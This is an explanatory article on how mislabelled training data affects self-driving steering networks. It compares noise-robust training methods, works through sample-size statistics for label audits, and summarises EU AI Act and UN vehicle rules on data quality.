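Label correction changes the labels during training. One version, called bootstrapping, replaces each label with a blend of the label and the network's current output. On average, this has no effect on a network trained with squared error. If the output is already the mean label, 0.01, then a blend of 80% label and 20% output turns 0.02 into 0.018 and −0.02 into −0.014, but the mean of all the new labels is still 0.01.

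Choi and colleagues compared several remedies on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In one test, they spread the wrong labels over all classes. In the other, they gave 45% of the pictures in each class the label of the next class. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled pictures, with their own method, ChoiceNet, in the last row.

| Training method | 50% noise, spread over classes | 45% moved to the next class |
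|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 48.9% | 49.5% |
| A second network weights the examples (MentorNet) | 71.1% | 58.1% |
| Two networks select examples (Co-teaching) | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Estimated error rates, then reversal | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| ChoiceNet | 85.2% | 70.3% |

When all the errors were in the same direction, ChoiceNet lost its lead, and the method that estimates error rates did far worse than using no remedy. The paper also describes a test in which the wrong digit labels were all zeros, which would be closer to a systematic fault. But the accuracies reported for this test exactly match those for shuffled labels, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers.

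### Five remedies compared on image classification

In *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (2022), Chan, Gujarati and colleagues compared five remedies for faulty training data on classifying photographs, traffic signs and chest X-rays, but not on steering. They mislabelled, deleted or repeated 10, 30 or 50% of the training images at random, and ran each configuration 20 times across seven network designs. They measured harm as the share of test images that a network got wrong after faulty training, out of those it got right after clean training.

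The remedies were robust losses, label correction with a trusted subset, ensembles in which five different networks vote, label smoothing, and distillation. Label smoothing gives the named class a probability of, say, 93% instead of 100% and divides the rest among the other classes. Distillation trains a second network partly on the outputs of the first.

One network's accuracy fell from 90% to 55% when 10% of the X-ray labels were wrong. The drop was much larger than the share of wrong labels, perhaps because the dataset had only 5,239 training pictures. The remaining harm was 5% with an ensemble or label smoothing, 13% with distillation, 15% with a robust loss and 29% with label correction.

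Ensembles gave the most consistent protection across all the tests, and label smoothing came second. The other remedies' results depended on the task. With half the labels wrong, label correction did best for one network on the photographs and X-rays but second worst on the traffic signs, which had 43 classes. Some remedies also lowered accuracy when the labels were clean. On the X-rays, the robust loss cut the same network's accuracy from 90% to 74%, and label correction cut it to 78%.

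Chan and colleagues found that deleting pictures of traffic signs did less damage than mislabelling the same share. This favours deleting examples with suspect labels when nobody has time to correct them. However, they deleted pictures at random, while a search for suspect driving labels tends to pick out rare manoeuvres.

Ensembles work because separately trained networks make different mistakes. If five networks each misclassify 20% of pictures independently, a majority is wrong on only 5.8%. For steering, averaging five outputs would more than halve the part of the error that differs between networks, but it would not reduce an offset they all share, such as 0.001. The car would also need five times the computing power for every decision.

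### ChoiceNet's separate outputs for right and wrong labels

ChoiceNet is designed to learn the correct command and the wrong labels at the same time. It builds on the mixture density network, which represents its output as a weighted sum of bell curves. Under heavy noise, that network often didn't give the most weight to the curve that matched the correct data. Choi and colleagues reserved the first curve for the correct data and linked the others to it by a correlation, ρ, between −1 and 1.

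The network calculates ρ for every input and every extra curve. On average, the centre of an extra curve is ρ times the centre of the first. In the 50-metre bend, the first curve can sit at 0.02 while another with a ρ of −1 sits at −0.02 and accounts for the reversed labels. The width of each curve also depends on ρ:

variance = (1 − ρ²) × base variance + a small constant

A curve with a ρ near zero is therefore wide, so it can account for scattered labels unrelated to the correct command. Training rewards the mixture for fitting all the labels and adds a squared-error term for the first curve alone. Another penalty shifts weight towards curves with a high ρ. After training, only the first curve supplies the output.

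Choi and colleagues tested ChoiceNet on a simple curve, flipping the sign of half the target values within one range of inputs. In that range, the network's extra curve took on a correlation (ρ) of −1, and its first curve stayed close to the correct function. Training with squared error would have averaged the two halves to zero. Targets outside that range were all correct, which probably helped ChoiceNet fit the right half. In the earlier test with random target values, ChoiceNet's error was 0.018 with 40% of targets replaced and 0.084 with 80%, compared with 0.452 and 0.829 for the squared-error network.

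They then trained controllers for two simulated bodies, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a walker, on 500 recorded pairs of states and actions. Some of the pairs came from an adversarial controller that had learned to go backwards, so the errors were systematic. The table gives the average score over 100 runs, where higher is better.

| Share of adversarial data | HalfCheetah, squared error | HalfCheetah, ChoiceNet | Walker, squared error | Walker, ChoiceNet |
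|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 853 | 2,068 | 537 | 2,754 |
| 20% | 373 | 1,499 | 1,156 | 1,888 |
| 30% | 971 | 2,036 | −728 | −267 |

ChoiceNet did better every time, but at 30% neither network could make the walker go forwards. The scores don't fall steadily as the data gets worse, so chance must account for part of the differences. The table also has no result for clean data, so we can't tell how much of the lost performance ChoiceNet recovered.

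The driving experiment used the simple simulator mentioned earlier, with parked cars on a straight road. The network chose a heading based on the car's distance from the lane centre and the free distance ahead in three lanes, rather than a camera image. People had recorded both careful and careless driving, using a keyboard to steer.

| Share of careless driving | Collisions, squared error | Collisions, ChoiceNet | Distance from lane centre, squared error | Distance from lane centre, ChoiceNet |
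|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 m | 0.31 m |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.44 m | 0.35 m |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 m | 0.35 m |
| 30% | 1.67% | 0% | 0.50 m | 0.37 m |
| 40% | 3.33% | 0.83% | 0.45 m | 0.37 m |

The collision figures are weak evidence for the clear safety gain that Choi and colleagues describe. They mention 50 runs, but 0.83% is one run in 120. If there were 120 runs, the difference in the last row is four collisions against one, which could easily be chance. The gain in lane position is more consistent. Plain squared error also did notably well, with no collisions until 30% of the data was careless.

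### Restoring noisy demonstrations

A more recent method repairs faulty examples so that the network can still learn from them. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, added noise to the recordings of expert controllers in simulation. They corrupted each state (the measurements that the network receives) and each action (the label) independently, with a probability of 20% in most tasks and 40% in one. The noise was random and averaged zero. Their procedure has four steps:

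1. Compress the actions with a small network and score each one by how isolated it is from its nearest neighbours. Do the same for the states.
2. Treat the less isolated half as clean and flag the other half.
3. Train a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in small steps, on pairs in which both parts look clean. It learns to restore an action from its state, or a state from its action.
4. Estimate how noisy each flagged part is, keep it if the noise is slight, and otherwise restore it. Discard pairs in which both parts are flagged.

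Ordinary behaviour cloning then trains on the result. The table gives means over five training runs, each tested 100 times.

| Simulated task | Trained on noisy data | Trained on restored data |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 44.4% success | 90.5% success |
| Push an object | 68.0% success | 79.6% success |
| Rotate a block in a robot hand | 45.6% success | 51.7% success |
| Walk on two legs | score of 4,457 | score of 5,066 |

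The gain is large in picking, but in rotating and walking it is no bigger than the typical spread between training runs. Since the noise affected the inputs as well as the labels, the results don't show how much of the gain comes from repairing labels alone.

The noise did more harm to more flexible networks. A diffusion policy, which generates actions with its own diffusion model, succeeded in 25.8% of picking attempts after training on noisy data, well below the rate for behaviour cloning. After training on restored data, it succeeded in 97.4%. An engineer who adopts a more powerful network may therefore have more reason to clean the training data.

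The method depends heavily on having a clean majority. Chen and colleagues also tried trusting 90% of the samples instead of 50%, which let in more noise and cut success to 53.8%. Trusting 40% cut it to 32.6%, because the procedure discarded too much data. The best value, 50%, came from the picking task with 20% noise, and a different dataset could need a different value.

They also tested what they call biased noise, in which every corrupted sample had an added offset of 0.4. Restoration raised the success rate in picking from 8.8% to 76.4% when the rest of the noise was Gaussian (bell-shaped), and from 0% to 35.8% when it was uniform. The offset shifted all the corrupted samples in the same direction, but it affected only a fifth of the states and a fifth of the actions, so the clean samples could still be used to correct the others. If every action had the same offset, the distances between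 actions would not change and none would look isolated.

Without an offset, restoration brought a gain in every case except uniform noise, at 72.0% against 74.8%. Chen and colleagues explain that uniform noise spreads samples evenly, so the wrong ones have close neighbours too. A steering delay could escape correction for a similar reason, because each late label is a normal steering value.

### What more data buys

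Naumann and colleagues measured how much a driving network gains from more data of the same kind. They trained it on ten datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours and recorded how far its predicted position lay from the recorded one after three seconds. With the error scaled to 1 for the worst result, the best-fitting curve was

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The second term shrinks by about 24% with each doubling of the data, while the first never shrinks. At 8,192 hours the network was off by 0.912 metres, and the second term accounts for less than 7% of that. By this fit, even unlimited data would leave an error of about 0.85 metres. The predicted costs of smaller gains are steep:

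| Reduction in error | In centimetres | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 2.7 | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 4.6 | about 273,000 hours |

Even these estimates may be too low. The curve the team fitted to at most 2,048 hours of data predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192 hours.

The constant term combines error from bad labels with the limits of the network and differences between drivers that no image can explain, so it does not isolate the effect of bad labels. A larger network reached the same 0.912 metres with about 3,000 hours. Naumann and colleagues did not vary the labels, and they attribute the flattening to the diminishing returns seen in other fields, not to data quality. But they suggest that human annotation of manoeuvres could reduce noise and make such curves more reliable.

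In closed-loop tests, the gains stopped much earlier. On two simulated highway routes with little traffic, the distance between failures increased up to 256 hours of training data and then levelled off at around one kilometre. Thirty-two times as much data brought no further improvement, and neither did altered training images or a larger planning stage. Naumann and colleagues suspect that the recordings lack examples of recovery, which additional recordings of ordinary driving would not supply.

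The effect of persistent label errors has to come from calculation. If the labels for a kind of scene have a shared error b and a random scatter σ, the typical error after averaging N independent labels is

√(b² + σ²/N)

With b at 0.001 and σ at 0.004, this gives 0.0014 for 16 labels, 0.0010 for 1,600 and 0.0010 for a million.

New data can dilute a fault if the new recordings don't share it. In the earlier example, 500 of the 2,000 sharp-bend frames had reversed signs, and the network learned half the correct command. Raising that to 95% would take 18,000 more correctly labeled sharp-bend frames, which would reduce the share of reversed frames to 2.5%. If 2% of frames show sharp bends, engineers would need 25 hours of new driving, while watching all the sharp bends in the original dataset would take 200 seconds at normal speed. If the new recordings pass through the same faulty software,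 the share of reversed frames stays at 25% however long the cars drive.

### Errors that only trusted data can reveal

Suppose the steering label for a bend is 0.02. The bend may require 0.02, or it may require 0.019 while a faulty sensor adds 0.001 to every label. The training file is identical in both cases, so any training method produces the same network, which is correct only in the first case. The same reasoning applies when every label is 0.2 seconds late, because the file could also have come from a driver who turns late.

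When most of the labels for one situation are wrong, a robust method can increase the harm. If 60% of the labels for the 50-metre bend have reversed signs, training with squared error produces a slight turn the wrong way (−0.004), while training with absolute error produces a full turn the wrong way (−0.02). Selecting low-loss examples would tend to discard the remaining correct labels.

Determining the correct values requires some knowledge from outside the labels. Mirroring can cancel an offset because it relies on the assumption that left and right bends need equal and opposite steering. A gyroscope or a surveyed bend can supply reference values for a sample of frames. Label correction trains its second network on such a sample, and some weighting methods use one to decide which examples should count.

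A trusted sample makes a shared offset or delay easy to correct. Once engineers have measured the fault, they can subtract 0.001 from every label or move every label two frames earlier, without reviewing the frames one by one. But the sample has to be free of the fault. Chan and colleagues ensured this by setting some pictures aside before they injected errors. A random sample of a car's own steering log would contain the same offset as the rest of the log.

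## How much label checking should precede deployment?

A label audit is a planned check that estimates how many labels are wrong and where they are. It can use a sample instead of the whole dataset. A few hundred independent checks can show that wrong labels are rare in one kind of situation, but the number of checks needed depends on how many wrong labels are acceptable there.

### What a clean sample shows

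If a share p of the labels is wrong, a reviewer who checks n labels drawn at random will find no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1% of the labels are wrong, the probability of finding no errors in 300 checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A random sample of 300 with no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

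p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so 100 clean checks support "below 3%" and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". If the reviewer finds one wrong label among 300, the bound rises to 1.6%. With three wrong labels it is 2.6%.

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every wrong label. If they notice only 80%, the bound for 300 clean checks is 3/(0.8 × 300) = 1.25%. Engineers can measure the reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many they catch.

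A team also can't keep drawing samples until one has no wrong labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a single sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of four such samples is clean is 18%.

### Frames, clips and cars

At ten frames a second, 300 frames can come from 30 seconds of driving. A wrong manoeuvre tag makes every frame of its clip wrong, so checking more than one frame per clip adds no information about that fault. If the 300 frames come from three ten-second clips, they count as three checks, and the upper bound on the error rate is 63% instead of 1%.

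Other faults affect only part of a clip. Survey statisticians handle this with a correction:

effective checks = frames checked / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames from each clip and ρ measures how alike the errors within a clip are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all frames right or all wrong). With ten frames from each of 30 clips and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 frames count as only 55 independent checks, and the bound is about 5%. Checking one clip from each of 300 recordings largely avoids the problem.

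A wrong steering zero affects everything that one car records, and a reviewer watching video won't notice a curvature error of 0.001. For such faults, checking every car with the gyroscope comparison described earlier makes more sense than sampling clips.

### Rare situations need their own samples

In an earlier example, 500 of 100,000 frames had labels with reversed signs, all of them among the 2,000 frames of sharp bends. If a team checked a random sample of 300 frames, about six would come from sharp bends, and there would be a 22% chance that the sample contained no wrong labels. The team could then correctly report an overall error rate below 1%, although a quarter of the sharp-bend labels were wrong. If it drew all 300 frames from sharp bends, it would find about 75 errors.

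Engineers should check separate samples of junctions and recovery manoeuvres. They should sort the clips using a map or the gyroscope rather than the steering label, because a sharp bend wrongly labelled 0 would otherwise be grouped with the straight roads, and the audit of sharp bends would miss it.

### An audit plan with numbers

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 hours of driving from 20 cars, cut into 360,000 ten-second clips. The team first decides how many wrong labels it can accept. The earlier calculation for the 50-metre bend at 10 metres per second showed that reversing the sign of 5% of the labels puts the car 44 centimetres off centre. The same formula gives 8 centimetres for 1%, so the team sets a limit of 1% for sharp bends. It applies the same limit to junctions and recoveries, where mistakes can also be dangerous, and accepts 3% on straight roads and gentle bends.

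| Situation | Clips in the dataset | Highest acceptable error rate | Clips to check if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight roads and gentle bends | 330,000 | 3% | 100 |
| Sharp bends | 14,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Junction turns | 14,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Recovery manoeuvres | 2,000 | 1% | 300 |

The audit then runs as follows:

1. Software compares each car's labels with its gyroscope, and engineers correct any offset, scale error or delay.
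2. The team draws clips at random within each situation, with at most one clip per recording.
3. Two reviewers separately watch each clip with the labelled path drawn over the video. They look for wrong signs, late labels, wrong tags and bad driving.
4. A third reviewer settles disagreements, and the team compares each upper bound with its limit.

If the two reviewers each spend three minutes on every one of the 1,000 clips, they need 100 hours in total. One person would need 18,000 hours to review the whole dataset at that speed.

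Suppose the reviewers find three mislabeled clips among the sharp bends, all processed by the same version of a program. The upper bound is 2.6%, so the dataset fails. The team repairs the program, relabels everything that version processed, and draws 300 new clips. Checking the old sample again would prove little, because the team has already fixed the errors it found there.

Each of the four bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 19%. For 95% confidence in all four together, the team would need about 440 clips instead of 300, and 150 instead of 100. There are only 2,000 recovery clips, so the team could check them all, which would take the two reviewers 200 hours.

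### Cost and benefit

Stricter limits require much more reviewing. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of sharp-bend labels are wrong takes 3,000 clean clips instead of 300, which adds 270 hours. In the 50-metre bend, that would reduce the possible offset from 8 centimetres to less than 1, but NVIDIA's human drivers typically strayed 20 centimetres from the lane centre. The extra hours would probably be more useful for auditing a situation that nobody has checked yet. However, this assumes the errors are spread over all sharp bends. If they all come from one junction, even 0.1% could matter there.

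Label faults take more work to correct after deployment. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, retraining a safety system creates a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before a controlled software update. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), from WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, similarly recommends that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Assuming such a correction takes 5,000 hours of work, a 100-hour audit would save time on average if it had more than a 2% chance of preventing one. This calculation leaves out any harm from a crash.

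### Measured gains from correcting labels

The most detailed results on driving data before and after relabelling come from object detection, not steering. Researchers relabelled KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 street images in which boxes mark the vehicles. They judged 612 of the original boxes (8.2%) to be wrong. They made three new versions of the labels. The first followed strict rules, such as requiring at least 20% of a vehicle to be visible. In the second, a person marked every vehicle they could identify. In the third, the researchers only deleted wrong boxes.

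They then trained three types of detector on the original labels and on each new version. Both full relabellings produced better detectors than the original labels, raising a standard accuracy score by up to 9%. Deleting wrong boxes without adding the missing ones was less reliable. It lowered the score of one detector, DETR, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because fewer examples remained.

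Deleting wrong boxes from the test labels also raised every detector's score without changing the detectors, so part of an apparent gain from cleaning can come from an easier or fairer test. The researchers trained only 12 networks, one for each combination of detector and labels, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Even under the strict rules, roughly 10% of the labels remained open to interpretation.

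In the experiments described earlier, robots also did better after researchers replaced mismatched instructions or restored noisy demonstrations, but neither experiment corrected motor commands alone. Apart from NVIDIA's informal report of steadier driving, no published study seems to have corrected a set of steering labels and compared the same network's driving before and after.

### The EU AI Act

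Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* (2026). A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, makes clear that this data includes the labels. Developers must also have suitable practices for labelling and cleaning data, but the article sets no maximum error rate or number of labels to check.

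Article 10 does not apply directly to cars that need type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before sale. These cars fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. It shows that under Article 2(2), only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in Section B products.

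Article 10 can still influence vehicle law indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* (2026) contains a clause that the Act adds to the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The clause requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 10, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components under that regulation. Springlex's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2024) shows a similar clause added to the type-approval regulation. This duty falls on the Commission, so a carmaker would face a binding rule on labels only if the Commission wrote one into vehicle law, for example into *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated driving systems.

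The 2026 amendments also narrowed "safety component" to exclude systems used only for purposes such as convenience. Any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so a network that steers a car almost certainly does. The new Article 60a lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check whether the AI meets Articles 8 to 15, which include the rule on data errors.

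For robots that count as machinery, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. These requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

### UN rules and technical standards

In June 2026 WP.29 adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The drafts covered systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some conditions, and left driver assistance to other rules (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

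It does so with a safety case. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafts relied more on this argument, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A label audit could be part of the evidence.

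ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Qualcomm developed a framework that follows this document and covers how developers collect, annotate, select and maintain data. Their main example is perception rather than steering.

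ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Abrecht and colleagues connect label quality to the standard's chain of cause and effect. When this chain is applied to steering, reversed signs in the training data leave the network with a weakness in sharp bends. A sharp bend then triggers that weakness, so the network steers too little and the car may leave its lane. Abrecht and colleagues note that the standard also requires developers to validate that the risk from unknown situations is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in use.

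UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, and AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning components, also rest on a structured safety argument. Developers who follow AMLAS justify the accuracy of their data as well as its relevance, completeness and balance.

### Evidence to show before release

No single result can show that a driving network is safe to release, so a developer would need to combine several.

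| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Label audit by situation | Wrong labels are rarer than a stated limit | Whether the remaining errors are harmless, and whether anyone overlooked a situation |
| Trusted test set | The network's commands match independently checked values | How the car behaves once its own errors change what it sees |
| Retraining comparison | Correcting the labels did or did not change performance | The effect of faults still present in both versions |
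| Closed-loop tests | The car completes the tested drives safely | How it behaves in situations that the tests did not include, and why it fails |

The labels in a trusted test set, like those in the trusted samples described earlier, must be free of the training data's faults. Abrecht and colleagues recommend withholding such a set from developers. They warn that even a withheld set can leak information through repeated scoring, because a team that tests many networks on it and keeps the best one gradually adapts to it. Images from the same area can also make training and test data too similar. Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, reduces this problem by using each city for only one purpose, such as training or testing.

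As in mutation testing, a retraining comparison needs several networks on each side. With five on each side, the difference must be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between training runs to be statistically significant, more than twice the difference needed with 20. A team that trains only a few networks could therefore miss a real improvement and wrongly conclude that the labels didn't matter.

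The rule for clean samples also applies to driving. If a car covers 3,000 kilometres without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one per 1,000 kilometres, assuming the test roads resemble those it will drive on later. Showing that failures occur less than once per million kilometres would take three million kilometres without one. Simulation can supply more distance, but it counts as evidence only if the simulated car fails in the same places as the real one.

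### Closed-loop performance or clean labels

There is a good case for giving closed-loop performance more weight than label purity. Passengers are affected by where the car goes, not by the error rate in a training file, and the UN drafts compare the system with a careful human driver. Accurate labels don't guarantee good driving, as NVIDIA found with the networks that followed image distortions. A few wrong labels may also do no harm, and Abrecht and colleagues note that small amounts of label noise in training can even help a network handle new data.

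A developer choosing between two networks should therefore prefer the one that drives better in realistic tests, even if its training labels are less accurate. The labels still need an audit, because test drives can easily miss faults in rare situations. Suppose a car meets a type of junction once every 1,000 kilometres and fails there one time in ten because of wrong labels. It would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 kilometres without a failure. If 5% of the labels for that type of junction are wrong, two reviewers could check 60 independent clips of it in six hours of work and would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label.
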